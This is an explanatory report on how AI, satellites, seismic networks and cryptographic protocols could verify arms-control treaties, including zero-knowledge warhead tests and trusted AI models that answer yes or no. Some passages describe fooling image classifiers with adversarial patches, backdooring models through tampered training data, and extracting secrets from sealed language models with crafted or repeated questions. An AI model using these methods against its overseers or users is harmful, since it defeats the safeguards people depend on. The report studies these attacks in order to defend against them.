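No government appears to have proposed that AI schedule, verify or enforce reductions in armed forces. The proposed biological weapons system comes closest, but it would check a ban that has been in force since 1975, with no timetable of cuts to manage. It would probably be an observer, with authority only if the convention's members made its findings binding. For nuclear weapons, the best-developed ideas come from outside government, such as a Federation of American Scientists plan to replace some inspections with satellites and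 AI.

The agreements on human control would also affect what a managing system could do. An AI could order a country to dismantle ten launchers without breaching the 2024 statement, since nobody would be using a nuclear weapon, but an AI enforcer with its own nuclear weapons would clearly breach it. Burnham's compact might also require that people be able to overrule the scheduler. That would make the system safer if it malfunctioned, but it would also let each government stop its own cuts.

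## How well can AI detect forbidden weapons without inspectors on the ground?

Satellites can already count most of the large objects that carry nuclear weapons, such as missile silos, submarines and bombers, and AI makes it practical to check them all often. Satellites do much worse with small objects, anything indoors, and violations that last only a few hours. Better software can search more images, but it can't recover details that the sensor never recorded.

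The most detailed plan for verifying arms limits without on-site inspectors is *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025), by researchers at Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists. It proposed that the United States and Russia keep New START's limits after the treaty expired and use satellites to check compliance.

### From a picture to an accusation

Monitoring from orbit uses two main kinds of satellite. Optical satellites take photographs, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send microwave pulses to the ground and measure the echoes. They work at night and through cloud, and are particularly good at finding metal objects.

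What a satellite can show depends on its resolution, roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. Morić and Korda adapted these figures for optical images from an American government brief of 1996:

| Target | To notice it | To tell its general type | To tell its exact type | To measure and describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and submarines | 10–30 m | 4.5–6 m | 0.6–1.5 m | 0.3–1 m |
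| Aircraft | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 1 m | 0.15 m |
| Missile sites | 3 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Vehicles | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.06 m |

Most high-resolution commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres wide. That is sharp enough to identify any of these targets in the open, but not to measure a vehicle. American spy satellites are about three times sharper. The public learned this in August 2019, when President Trump tweeted a secret picture of a failed Iranian missile launch and amateurs worked out from the shadows and the camera angle which satellite had probably taken it.

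The satellite also has to pass over at the right time. Sandia National Laboratories estimated in 2000 that loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours. A satellite that passed once a week would have only a 7 per cent chance of seeing a loading that began at a random time, and because orbits are predictable, a cheat would schedule the loading between passes. Enough satellites would make the gap between passes shorter than the loading time. According to Morić's simulations, commercial satellites alone already pass often enough.

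The images then go to a model trained on pictures that people have labelled, for example as bombers or fuel trucks. The model scores each object, and its operators choose the score that triggers an alarm. If they set it lower, the model misses fewer bombers but mistakes more fuel trucks for them. Other programs compare two images of the same place and mark what has changed. Analysts review the alarms, order sharper images of the worrying objects and compare them with other intelligence.

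If the suspicion remains, the government asks the other side to explain. Morić and Korda want a joint commission for this, like the one New START had. They consider a refusal to explain a better sign of cheating than most of what inspectors find on a visit. But a government may have other reasons to refuse, as Iraq did when inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's residences. SIPRI observed in 1985 that photographs and seismic traces can at best raise suspicions, and that deciding whether they prove a violation is far more subjective and political. AI has made it much easier to find suspicious activity but has done little to help governments decide whether it proves a violation.

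### How the observed country would help

National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors of its own that a country uses to monitor a rival without the rival's help. In the 1960s President Johnson told Moscow that the United States was prepared to place "maximum reliance" on them. According to the Arms Control Association, this was probably a key reason the Soviet Union agreed to begin the SALT negotiations. The second SALT agreement, signed in 1979, never came into force, but both countries observed it until 1986 and checked each other mainly by satellite and other intelligence.

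Under cooperative technical means, the observed country deliberately makes its weapons easier to see. In Morić and Korda's plan, the United States and Russia would first recommit to New START's limits, resume exchanging data, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They could do this informally, without a Senate-ratified treaty, and China, Britain and France could join later. Each side would then expose its weapons to the other's satellites, using methods suited to each type of weapon.

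Missile silos are the easiest to detect. A silo for an American Minuteman missile is about 24 metres deep and 8 metres wide, and digging it produces some 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, analysts outside government found hundreds of new silos in China in two months. To check whether a silo holds a missile, the inspecting country could name the silo and a time window, and the host country would open the door while a satellite passed overhead. Morić and Korda think images with 10-centimetre pixels could probably show whether a missile is there in good weather. The host could make this easier by lighting the inside, painting the missile's cover a distinctive colour, or putting radar reflectors in empty silos.

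Submarines would open their missile hatches in port, but commercial images can't always show what is in the tubes. In one image at 30-centimetre resolution of a submarine with five hatches open, the bumps in the tubes could be missile canisters or protective seals against water.

Radar satellites would monitor air bases in all weather, and an AI program would identify and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, an optical satellite would read a code painted on each bomber to check that it was where it should be. The codes are needed because the nuclear-capable B-52 differs from the conventional version by a fin on each side about 30 centimetres long, which would fill a single pixel of a commercial image.

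Mobile launchers could also carry codes, or a simple mark for each base, but they could cover these on patrol, because a rival that can follow a launcher can also attack it. The satellites would therefore count only the launchers displaying their marks. New START had a similar gap, because Russia often had enough time to drive its mobile launchers away in the hour between the announcement of an inspection and the closing of the base.

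Warheads are harder to count than the missiles that carry them. One solution is a counting rule, as New START had for bombers. If the rule assigned four warheads to every missile of a certain type, 100 such missiles would count as 400 warheads, however many they carried. The total would be easy to check but misleading if some missiles carried eight. Alternatively, one country could choose a missile, and the missile's owner could remove its nose cover to show a passing satellite the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere.

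These remote checks would disturb a base less than a visit does, so countries might accept more of them. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, thirty remote checks a year would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it, compared with 65 per cent for New START's ten. The 96 per cent figure assumes that the satellite could count the cones reliably and that the host had no time to change them.

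Satellite images can't distinguish a real warhead from a decoy. When a host declared an object a decoy, New START inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear. An analyst with only satellite images would have to count every cone as a warhead, so a missile with four warheads and two similar-looking decoys would count as six. That count is an upper limit, and the host has little reason to inflate it. Decoys matter more when a country wants to look weaker than it is, for instance by hiding a missile under a cover that resembles the floor of an empty silo.

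The plan would also cover shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 and the United States about 200. Weapons in storage are the most difficult part. Satellites can't see into a bunker, so Morić and Korda would monitor the roads instead. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, which depends on the exact distance to the ground. The phases from two passes match if nothing has moved in between, but a truck driving across the ground makes them differ along its tracks. The company ICEYE found military vehicle tracks this way near Yelnya in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine. The host could help by covering the roads with compacted sand or laying heavy chains across them, which trucks would disturb. It could also block the bunker doors with concrete that would take heavy equipment to remove.

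Even this plan needs some inspectors. Morić and Korda would send people to check that a site is empty before satellites are used to confirm that it stays empty. They expect countries to find these visits easier to accept, since the inspectors would see no weapons.

Morić and Korda suggest in one place that full cooperation would make the two arsenals as transparent as New START did. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that the chance of detecting cheating would start lower than under New START and approach it over time. The cautious version fits the evidence better. The State Department couldn't rule out a small excess of Russian warheads in 2024, but it was highly confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. It reached that conclusion without Russian cooperation, which suggests that satellites and other intelligence are already enough to rule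 out a large build-up. Cooperation would mostly help to rule out a small one.

### How often does the software get it right?

Morić and Korda illustrate the plan with radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base, in which an algorithm detects and classifies planes and helicopters. They don't report how often the algorithm was wrong, and images of one base would not be enough to show how it performs in snow, at an unfamiliar base, or against someone trying to fool it.

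Much better measurements exist for seismic monitoring. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and although it has not come into force, its organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of sensors. When several stations detect shaking at about the same time, a program groups the detections into an event and estimates where and when it happened. The program often combines unrelated tremors by mistake. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 587,407 of these automatic events from 2013 to 2023, of which human experts later rejected 58 per cent.

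Unlike the automatic program, the experts take into account the stations that detected nothing. Suppose three stations would each have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an earthquake of a given size at a given place. If none of them did, either there was no such earthquake or all three missed it, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Cohen and colleagues built this reasoning into their software. They trained it on events up to November 2022 and tested it on the 61,658 events of the following year, setting the threshold so that it kept 95 per cent of the real ones.

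| Model | False events removed |
|---|---|
| Simple model without the new clues | 30% |
| Simple model with the new clues | 59% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) with the new clues | 72% |

If 58 per cent of the test year's events were false, as in the whole period, the best model would have thrown out about 25,800 of 36,000 false events, along with about 1,300 real ones. The experts would still have had 34,600 events to review, 29 per cent of them false.

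The random forest's decisions are harder to explain than the simple model's, and Cohen and colleagues think a treaty organisation needs decisions it can explain. Using the simple model would give the experts about 12 more false events to check each day. That seems acceptable if it lets them show an accused government how they reached their conclusion.

Even if a classifier keeps 95 per cent of real events, somebody could try to hide a bomb test among the 5 per cent it discards. Cohen and colleagues therefore stopped their final classifier from using an event's location directly. Location would have helped it predict which events were real, but a government that knew which places the software tended to dismiss could have tested a bomb in one of them.

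This software only detects whether something shook the ground, and identifying the cause is a separate task. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita and Denolle, 2025) compares models for telling apart earthquakes, explosions, surface events and noise, using about 200,000 recordings of more than 70,000 events in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. Neural networks that used spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time, worked best. These results may not carry over to the test-ban network, because it is spread thinly over the planet, while a regional network has many stations close to the earthquakes it records.

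Some explosions are too weak for any of this to help. CTBTO (2026), the test-ban organisation, puts its detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT. On 22 June 2020 its sensors picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, near the place where the United States says China carried out a test. The American estimate of the test's yield, 10 tons, is a fiftieth of that limit, and the organisation cannot tell from its data what caused either event. The treaty provides other ways to investigate disputed claims, but nobody can use them until nine more countries ratify it.

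*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes a method for estimating the size of very small nuclear tests from gamma rays. Satellite images of site preparations help establish when the test happened. Someone would presumably have to get a detector close to the debris. The paper also suggests that a limit on the size of tests might be much easier to verify than a complete ban.

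AI is already used to review surveillance video. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had more than 1,300 cameras in nuclear facilities in 2021. In *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, Sokolov (2021) named accuracy and false alarms as problems for both video review and checks on spent fuel.

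The agency's researchers have concentrated on the heavy casks that carry spent reactor fuel. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (2021), Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues tested a program on 475 camera images, and it achieved a mean average precision of 92.9 per cent. This score reflects both how many of the casks the program found and how many of its finds were casks, so it does not mean that the program missed 7 per cent of them. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (2024) describes a later system that followed casks from the cooling pond to dry storage much more accurately than the motion detector that inspectors normally used. Inspectors still interpreted its findings.

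A newer tool serves Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the events needing close human review in a six-month period from 700 to 11 "while still spotting everything that matters". This would save reviewers a lot of time, but the miss rate is hard to measure with so few important events. Even if all 11 events mattered and the tool caught every one, a tool that misses one important event in five would still have a 9 per cent chance of catching all 11.

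Video review is also easier than watching a rival from space because the cameras are fixed, the casks are large and familiar, and the building's owner has agreed to the cameras.

### A hundred false alarms for one violation

Even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a program checks 2,000 sites once a week, or 104,000 checks a year, and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of them. That makes 104 false alarms a year. If there is one real violation, and the program has a 95 per cent chance of catching it, the expected share of alarms that are real is

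0.95 / (0.95 + 104) = 0.9 per cent

A government that challenged its rival over every alarm would make about two accusations a week, nearly all of them false. Coe and Vaynman pointed out that false accusations weaken the rival's reason to comply.

Follow-up checks can remove most false alarms while keeping most real ones. Suppose an analyst reviews every alarm, dismissing 90 per cent of the false ones and keeping 95 per cent of the real ones. A different kind of satellite then takes a new image of each remaining site, which rules out 95 per cent of the remaining false alarms and again keeps 95 per cent of the real ones.

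| Stage | False alarms a year | Chance that the violation is still on the list | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 104 | 95% | 0.9% |
| After the analyst | 10.4 | 90% | 8% |
| After the new image | 0.5 | 86% | 62% |

The government would now have a case to raise once or twice a year, and it would more often be right than wrong. But the chance of missing the violation has risen from 5 to 14 per cent.

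The calculation assumes that the checks make errors independently. An analyst who looks at the same blurred image as the program may well make the same mistake, so reviewing that image again helps much less than taking a new one.

Long-lasting violations are much easier to confirm. A silo takes months to build, so the program could wait until it had flagged a site two weeks in a row. If its errors were random, it would then produce only about one false alarm every ten years. But the errors probably wouldn't be random. All 104 false alarms could come from two oddly shaped sheds that the program flagged every week. An analyst could clear both in an afternoon and tell the program to ignore them, but either shed would then be a good place to hide a missile launcher.

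Waiting a week is too slow to catch a missile loading that takes 12 hours. Detecting short violations requires frequent passes, and each extra pass adds chances for a false alarm. Checking the same 2,000 sites twice a day at the same error rate would produce 1,460 false alarms a year.

### Hiding, decoys and altered images

A country can cheat by hiding a weapon, altering the signal it gives off, or manipulating the software that interprets the signal. Hiding is the oldest method, and can involve building indoors, moving weapons at night, or waiting until the satellites have passed.

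*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Piotrowski, 2026) describes how a country can muffle an underground nuclear test by decoupling, which American officials say China did in 2020. The tester puts the device in a containment vessel inside an underground cavity, which limits the seismic waves it sends out. The American accusation is based on a tremor with a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Decoupling makes such a case almost impossible to settle from a distance, because an observer would expect a weak signal from either a muffled test or a harmless tremor.

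Inflatable missiles and painted covers can fool people as well as software, but other tricks work only on software. An attacker who has a copy of an image classifier, or can train a similar one, can calculate a pattern that pushes the classifier's score in the wrong direction. If the pattern were printed on a sheet and laid across a bomber's wings, the program might report empty concrete, while a human would see a bomber with a strange sheet on it. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses threats of this kind to satellite analysis and cites experiments with patches that serve as camouflage against aerial detection. It also cites work on backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a certain mark appears in its input.

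These attacks are a particular problem for cooperative technical means, because the observed country paints the codes on its own launchers and bombers. If it could choose the design, it would be allowed to put any pattern it liked where the rival's software was sure to scan. The two sides would therefore have to agree on plain, standard markings. Each country would also be safer if it kept its model secret and trained it on images it had collected itself. The gamma-ray paper makes a similar point about its own method, in which the verifying side fully controls only the training of the model.

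Combining different sensors makes cheating harder. Paint that confuses an optical classifier doesn't change a vehicle's radar echo, and a metal reflector that imitates a truck on radar won't look like one in a photograph. A state hiding weapons would have to fool both sensors and the analyst.

A country that uses its own satellites is in less danger from forged images than one that relies on outside suppliers, since a forger would have to break into the link between the satellite and the analyst. Morić and Korda favor commercial imagery because a government can publish it without revealing what its spy satellites can do. But image generators have made convincing fakes easy to produce, and a government could publish one to accuse a rival falsely, or could dismiss a genuine picture as fake. The best test is to compare the image with one that another company took of the same place at about the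 same time. The shadows and camera angle should also match the satellite's known orbit, though a careful forger would calculate them correctly.

Concealment and detection both keep improving. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, put this into a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is a country's ability to develop nuclear weapons unseen at time t and D is the world's ability to detect it. They set P at 20 and D at 50 today, so the index starts at −30 and detection has the lead. They then let P grow along a smooth curve, driven by commercial AI that helps with design and engineering, while D improves in jumps, usually after a scandal. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led to stronger inspection powers in 1997. If P climbed to 60 before the next scandal lifted D from 50 to 70, cheats would have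 the advantage in between.

Allison and Herzog offer the index as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast, and they chose the starting values themselves. The danger follows largely from the assumption that detection improves only in jumps. That assumption is fair for international agencies, which adopt new tools slowly, but it seems too pessimistic for the United States or China, whose intelligence services can start using a new model as soon as it is useful.

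### What is easy to see and what is not

The weapons that are easiest to count remotely are mostly the ones that earlier treaties already limited.

| What a treaty might limit | What remote sensors can record | What they leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Digging, loading vehicles, open doors | Whether a cover hides a missile |
| Warships and submarines | Ships under construction or in port | What is in a closed missile tube |
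| Stored warheads | Bunkers, fences, tracks on the road | How many warheads are inside |
| Dangerous pathogens | Laboratory buildings, published research, purchases | What is growing in a tank, and why |
| Drones | Factories and deliveries | How many are for military use |
| Software upgrades | Almost nothing | Whether a weapon has gained a new ability |

Satellites can only partly monitor stored warheads. They can show that trucks have not visited a bunker, which is valuable if both sides agree on how many warheads it held at the start. They can't establish that number, and they won't reliably catch a few warheads leaving in an ordinary van. Making plutonium or enriched uranium requires large plants, but as Allison and Herzog note, a country can turn the material into a weapon in a small laboratory.

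An AI that read every scientific paper and shipping record might find signs of forbidden work on pathogens, such as a laboratory buying far more growth medium than its published research requires. The AI system proposed for the biological weapons ban could produce such leads, but someone would still have to visit the laboratory. A drone factory is visible from space, but its owner can sell the same model to farmers and soldiers, and a few closed lorries can carry away a night's output.

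Remote checks have one advantage over visits, which is that inspectors can't carry away physical traces that might reveal unrelated secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of an inspector who comes to look at a battleship and leaves with dust from the naval base on their shoes. However, software that combines thousands of satellite images may expose other secrets.

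Software upgrades are the hardest to detect. An update could allow a drone that once needed a human pilot to choose its own targets, without changing how it looks from above. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could tell two types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off. Trained experts could repeat that measurement and check it against an objective standard, but there is no comparable way to predict what an AI system will do. To verify a limit on military software, a country would need access to its rival's code and computers, which governments guard much more closely than the number of their silos.

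## Can a state prove compliance without revealing secrets, and can both sides trust the software?

When satellites can't show whether a country is keeping a treaty, a person or machine has to look inside its bases, factories or computers, and may learn far more than that. Physicists and cryptographers have found ways to limit what the inspecting side learns, and the most reliable of them use no AI. AI could extend the idea to logbooks, orders and laboratory notes, which are too untidy for a mathematical proof, but both sides would then have to trust the AI.

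### When better monitoring is also better spying

Jane Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that a new monitoring technology can make a treaty harder to reach even if it detects more cheating. The effect depends largely on whether the monitored country has to consent to its use. A satellite can photograph a rival's bases without its consent, whether or not there is a treaty, so a treaty that relies on satellites exposes nothing new.

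A device inside a missile factory needs the host's consent, and it must meet a test Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The two governments must be able to limit what the device collects, and the host must be able to see that the limit holds. A human inspector does poorly by this standard. The host can choose the inspector's route and confiscate the notebook afterwards, but can't control where the inspector looks or find out what they remember. A fixed camera does better, because both sides can check where it points and how much detail it records.

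Secrets are harder to protect from AI than from a camera alone, because the host may know exactly which pictures left the factory and still not know what the rival's software could work out from them. The rival could show the host how the software works, but its armed forces probably use similar methods, so it has good reason to refuse. 3D printing is more promising because a factory that prints weapon parts works from digital files, and its owner could let the other side check those files and the printer's log. The other side might still learn from them which parts wear out quickly, and so which weapons are unreliable.

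Technology also changes what the monitored country can hide. The other side will demand more access if violations become easier to hide, but the monitored country can grant more with less risk if secrets outside the treaty also become easier to hide. Vaynman expects most inventions to have both effects, and thinks AI will probably do more to hide violations than to protect other secrets.

The overall forecast is that AI will help treaties that rely on satellites and hurt those that rely on on-site access. Inspectors there may keep using cameras and their own eyes because everyone understands what these can reveal. The pessimism about access is most convincing when one side owns the software and receives whatever it finds, and less so when the device belongs to neither side and reports a single word.

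### A green light or a red one

An information barrier is a sealed device that measures something secret and displays only the result of a check. To confirm that a container holds a warhead, for instance, the device could record the radiation coming out and then show a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure. It would keep the radiation data hidden because the data would give away the weapon's design.

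*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains why such a device is hard to agree on. The host must be certain that it leaks nothing, and the inspector must be certain that the light reflects a real measurement. The device will probably stay with the host between inspections, so the host could rewire it to show green for an empty container. The inspector might want to take it apart after an inspection to rule this out, but by then the device has handled the host's secrets. Even if both sides design the device together, the inspector still has to know that the one in the room matches the design.

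The check can also be too simple. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a system that confirmed only a few agreed properties, such as the presence of plutonium and a minimum mass. If the minimum were 2 kilograms and a warhead contained 4, the host could remove nearly half the plutonium and still pass. Comparing the whole radiation pattern with that of a known warhead would expose this, but the pattern is much more sensitive information than the mass.

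### A test that never records the secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a way to make that comparison without recording the pattern. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups of marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that both cups hold the same number, N, without telling him what N is. She secretly puts 100 − N marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup Alice pours into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If each holds 100, the cups probably match, and Bob still doesn't know N. If the cups hold 30 and 40, Alice can prepare buckets of 70 and 60 to hide the difference, but half the time Bob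 will choose the opposite pairing and count 90 and 110.

The warhead test works like this game, played at many points at once. A beam of neutrons passes through an object into a row of detectors, which count the neutrons that get through. This example has three detectors, and each would count 100 neutrons if nothing stood in the way. In the fake, the host has replaced part of the core with something lighter.

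| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that get through a real warhead | 30 | 70 | 45 |
| Count the host loads beforehand | 70 | 30 | 55 |
| Final reading for a real warhead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutrons that get through the fake | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| Final reading for the fake | 100 | 120 | 100 |

The two sides start with one warhead that the inspector believes is genuine, perhaps because the inspector chose it from a deployed missile. The host privately loads each of two sets of detectors with the "negative" of a real warhead. The inspector decides which set goes behind the genuine warhead and which behind the object under test. Both objects then go in front of the beam. If the objects match, every detector reads 100, a result the inspector could have predicted before the test.

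A cheating host would load one set to suit the fake, with 70, 10 and 55. If the inspector puts that set behind the fake, every detector reads 100 and the host escapes detection. If the inspector puts it behind the genuine warhead, the readings are 100, 80 and 100 for the warhead and 100, 120 and 100 for the fake. Over five rounds, the host has only a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection every time. The wrong readings also reveal something about how the real warhead differs from the fake, so a host that cheats puts its secrets at risk. An honest host that loads the detectors carelessly runs the same risk.

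The random scatter in the counts could leak the secret too. Neutron counts vary by about the square root of their average. If the host could load exactly 70 counts into the first detector and 30 into the second, the first total would vary by about 5 and the second by about 8, and an inspector who saw enough readings could infer the secret counts of 30 and 70. The host therefore loads the detectors with the same kind of neutron beam, which adds its own scatter. The combined scatter is then about 10 at every detector, whatever the warhead looks like.

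Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes contain no electronics for either side to tamper with. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead. The team preloaded seven detectors with enough bubbles that a matching object would bring each to about 1,200. At that count the scatter is only about 3 per cent, so the fake in the example would stand out.

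The matching object gave readings consistent with chance. Three fakes, in which the experimenters had reversed the pattern or added or removed a steel cube, failed by a very wide margin. The fourth had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would produce readings at least that unusual about once in 77 tests, so the result was suspicious but not conclusive. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold or repeated tests for differences of that size.

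They also worked out how well the method would do with a larger batch. Suppose a host presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference warhead, with nine sets of detectors loaded for the fakes and one for the real thing. The inspector assigns the sets at random, so there is a one-in-ten chance that everything lines up and the host escapes. Otherwise there is at least one mismatch, which the measurement might still miss. If it misses 10 per cent of them, the host escapes with probability

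0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Philippe and colleagues say that this "may be sufficient to deter" cheating, and a second independent round would cut it to under 4 per cent.

The experiment used no nuclear material and only one angle and one neutron energy, so it demonstrated the principle, not a finished instrument. The method also requires a genuine warhead for comparison. It can show that nine objects match that warhead, but it cannot detect a tenth that the host keeps in an undeclared bunker.

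### Sealed records and signed readings

A warhead spends most of its life in storage or in transit, where inspectors cannot examine it with a neutron beam. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, designed a "passport" for each warhead that would let a rival state check the warhead's history without reading the records.

The passport relies on a hash function, which turns any record into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the record, and any change to the record produces a different code. Whenever a warhead moves, its owner adds a long random number to the new record, hashes it, and gives the rival the resulting code. Without the random number, the rival could try all of the roughly 18 million combinations of 1,000 warheads, 50 bases and 365 days and see which gave the same code. The rival can later ask to see a particular old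 record and check that it matches the code. The owner also proves mathematically that each update obeys the treaty, for instance that the warhead went to a permitted site, without naming the site.

Neither government is likely to trust a hash function designed by the other, so Perry and Zhukov combine an American function with a Russian one. The codes stay secure as long as at least one of the two remains unbroken.

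This prevents an owner from changing its records later, but the records could be false from the start. Perry and Zhukov argue that both governments already keep accurate databases of their warheads, because a false one could lead them to lose track of a weapon. That is a good reason to expect the listed warheads to be where the database puts them, but a weaker reason to expect the list to be complete, since a government could keep separate records of a small secret stock.

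Sensor readings also need protection from tampering. A camera or seismometer in a rival's territory can sign each reading digitally, using a secret key stored inside the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading came from that sensor and was not altered on the way. But the signature does not show whether the camera was looking at a real launcher or a photograph of one.

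On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether any signature that a treaty sensor might use is at risk. If one is, anyone who could calculate the secret key could forge readings that look perfect, with the same dangers as forged satellite images.

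It would be sensible to use the newer standards but assume that they may fail as well. A sensor could sign each reading with two unrelated methods, as in Perry and Zhukov's use of two hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. Both governments could also store copies of the readings on the day they arrive, so that a forgery made years later would conflict with the other side's copy. Sensors that stay in place for decades will eventually need new signature software. Because any way of installing an update could also be used to tamper with the sensor, both sides would have to be present for the installation.

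Encrypted secrets are harder to protect over time than digital signatures. If the two sides exchange encrypted inventories and agree not to open them, each can keep the other's file and wait for a way to decrypt it. Switching to better encryption later does not protect the copy the rival already has.

### A model that sees both sides' secrets

Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral party that would see everything and reveal only whether a state is complying, which raises the question of who that party could be. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model in this kind of role, though none of its examples is about arms control. In the closest example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords safely. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer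 only YES or NO.

To check compliance with a treaty, countries A and B would agree on a model, the exact question, the records the model may read and the answers it may give. A would load its maintenance logs, fuel orders and movement records. The model might then compare the fuel A's launchers used with the number of launchers A declared, and report "consistent", "inconsistent" or "unclear". Shumailov and colleagues require that the model keep no memory between sessions, that nothing leave the machine except the agreed answer, and that both sides be able to confirm which model ran and on what instructions. They say current technology can meet these conditions only in part.

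| | Cryptographic protocol | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable questions | Exactly defined ones, such as whether a total exceeds 700 | Loosely defined ones, such as whether a set of logs looks complete |
| Why the secrets stay secret | Breaking the protocol means solving a mathematical problem that seems too hard | The machine is sealed and allows only certain answers |
| Why the answer is right | A proof | The model did well in tests |
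| Main cost | Rises steeply with the complexity of the question | Running the model |

The model's guarantees are clearly weaker than cryptography's, and some of that weakness will remain however good models become. Nobody can prove that a model has correctly judged whether a logbook "looks complete", because the phrase has no exact definition. If a question has an exact definition, cryptography is the better choice, and a model could help put the question into a form cryptography can handle.

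Engineers can also run the model under cryptographic protection, so that the machine's owner never sees the data. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system in which a small model takes about five minutes to produce each token, roughly a word. That is too slow for conversation but might be acceptable for a one-word verdict once a month. Larger models and longer records would take much longer.

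Duddu and He built a faster version of the go-between. They ran small language models inside a protected area of a chip that the computer's owner cannot read, then attacked them with questions designed to extract names, places and dates from private documents. Without further defences, two of the three models leaked secrets nearly every time. With special training and a second model checking each answer, the leak rate fell to 5 per cent or less. The true rate is probably higher, because they counted only secrets that a separate program had flagged beforehand.

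Even a low leak rate can be too high for a military secret. At 1 per cent, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. These models answered in sentences, and a model that can answer only yes or no leaks far less per answer, but the leaks add up. If B could choose its own questions, it could ask whether a particular launcher was in the first 500 of 1,000 possible hiding places, keep halving the list, and find the launcher with ten answers. Both sides therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them.

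A system that schedules cuts could not work this way, because it has to tell each side which launchers to remove and when. The go-between is better suited to checking one fact at a time, and a simpler program that both sides can read could hold the timetable.

### Who would build, host and inspect it?

Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chipmakers, and their machine used parts from Intel and Nvidia. China and Russia would have obvious reasons not to trust two American companies with their military records, and the United States would likewise distrust a Chinese chip. Duddu and He also leave out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as a chip's timing or power use. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host but do not say where rivals would find one.

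The two sides could instead build the machine together. Vaynman recommends this for monitoring software, because each side's experts would then know what it can and cannot do. The Joint Verification Experiments set a precedent late in the Cold War, when American and Soviet teams measured nuclear tests together. Shumailov and colleagues imagine X-raying the chip to compare it with its blueprint, giving the machine memory that engineers can wipe after each session, and enclosing it in metal to block radio signals.

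In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine similar equipment for treaties that limit AI. They describe small groups of chips that both sides could guard together, and monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. They conclude that states could eventually use such methods with confidence, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones without much more research into making them secure. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

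Random selection would help with the hardware, as it does in the neutron test, where the inspector takes some detectors home to check them. Suppose A supplies 100 chips and B dismantles 20 chosen at random. B will probably pick at least one bad chip if A has tampered with ten but, as with inspection zones, will probably miss a single one. B's experts also have to recognise the tampering.

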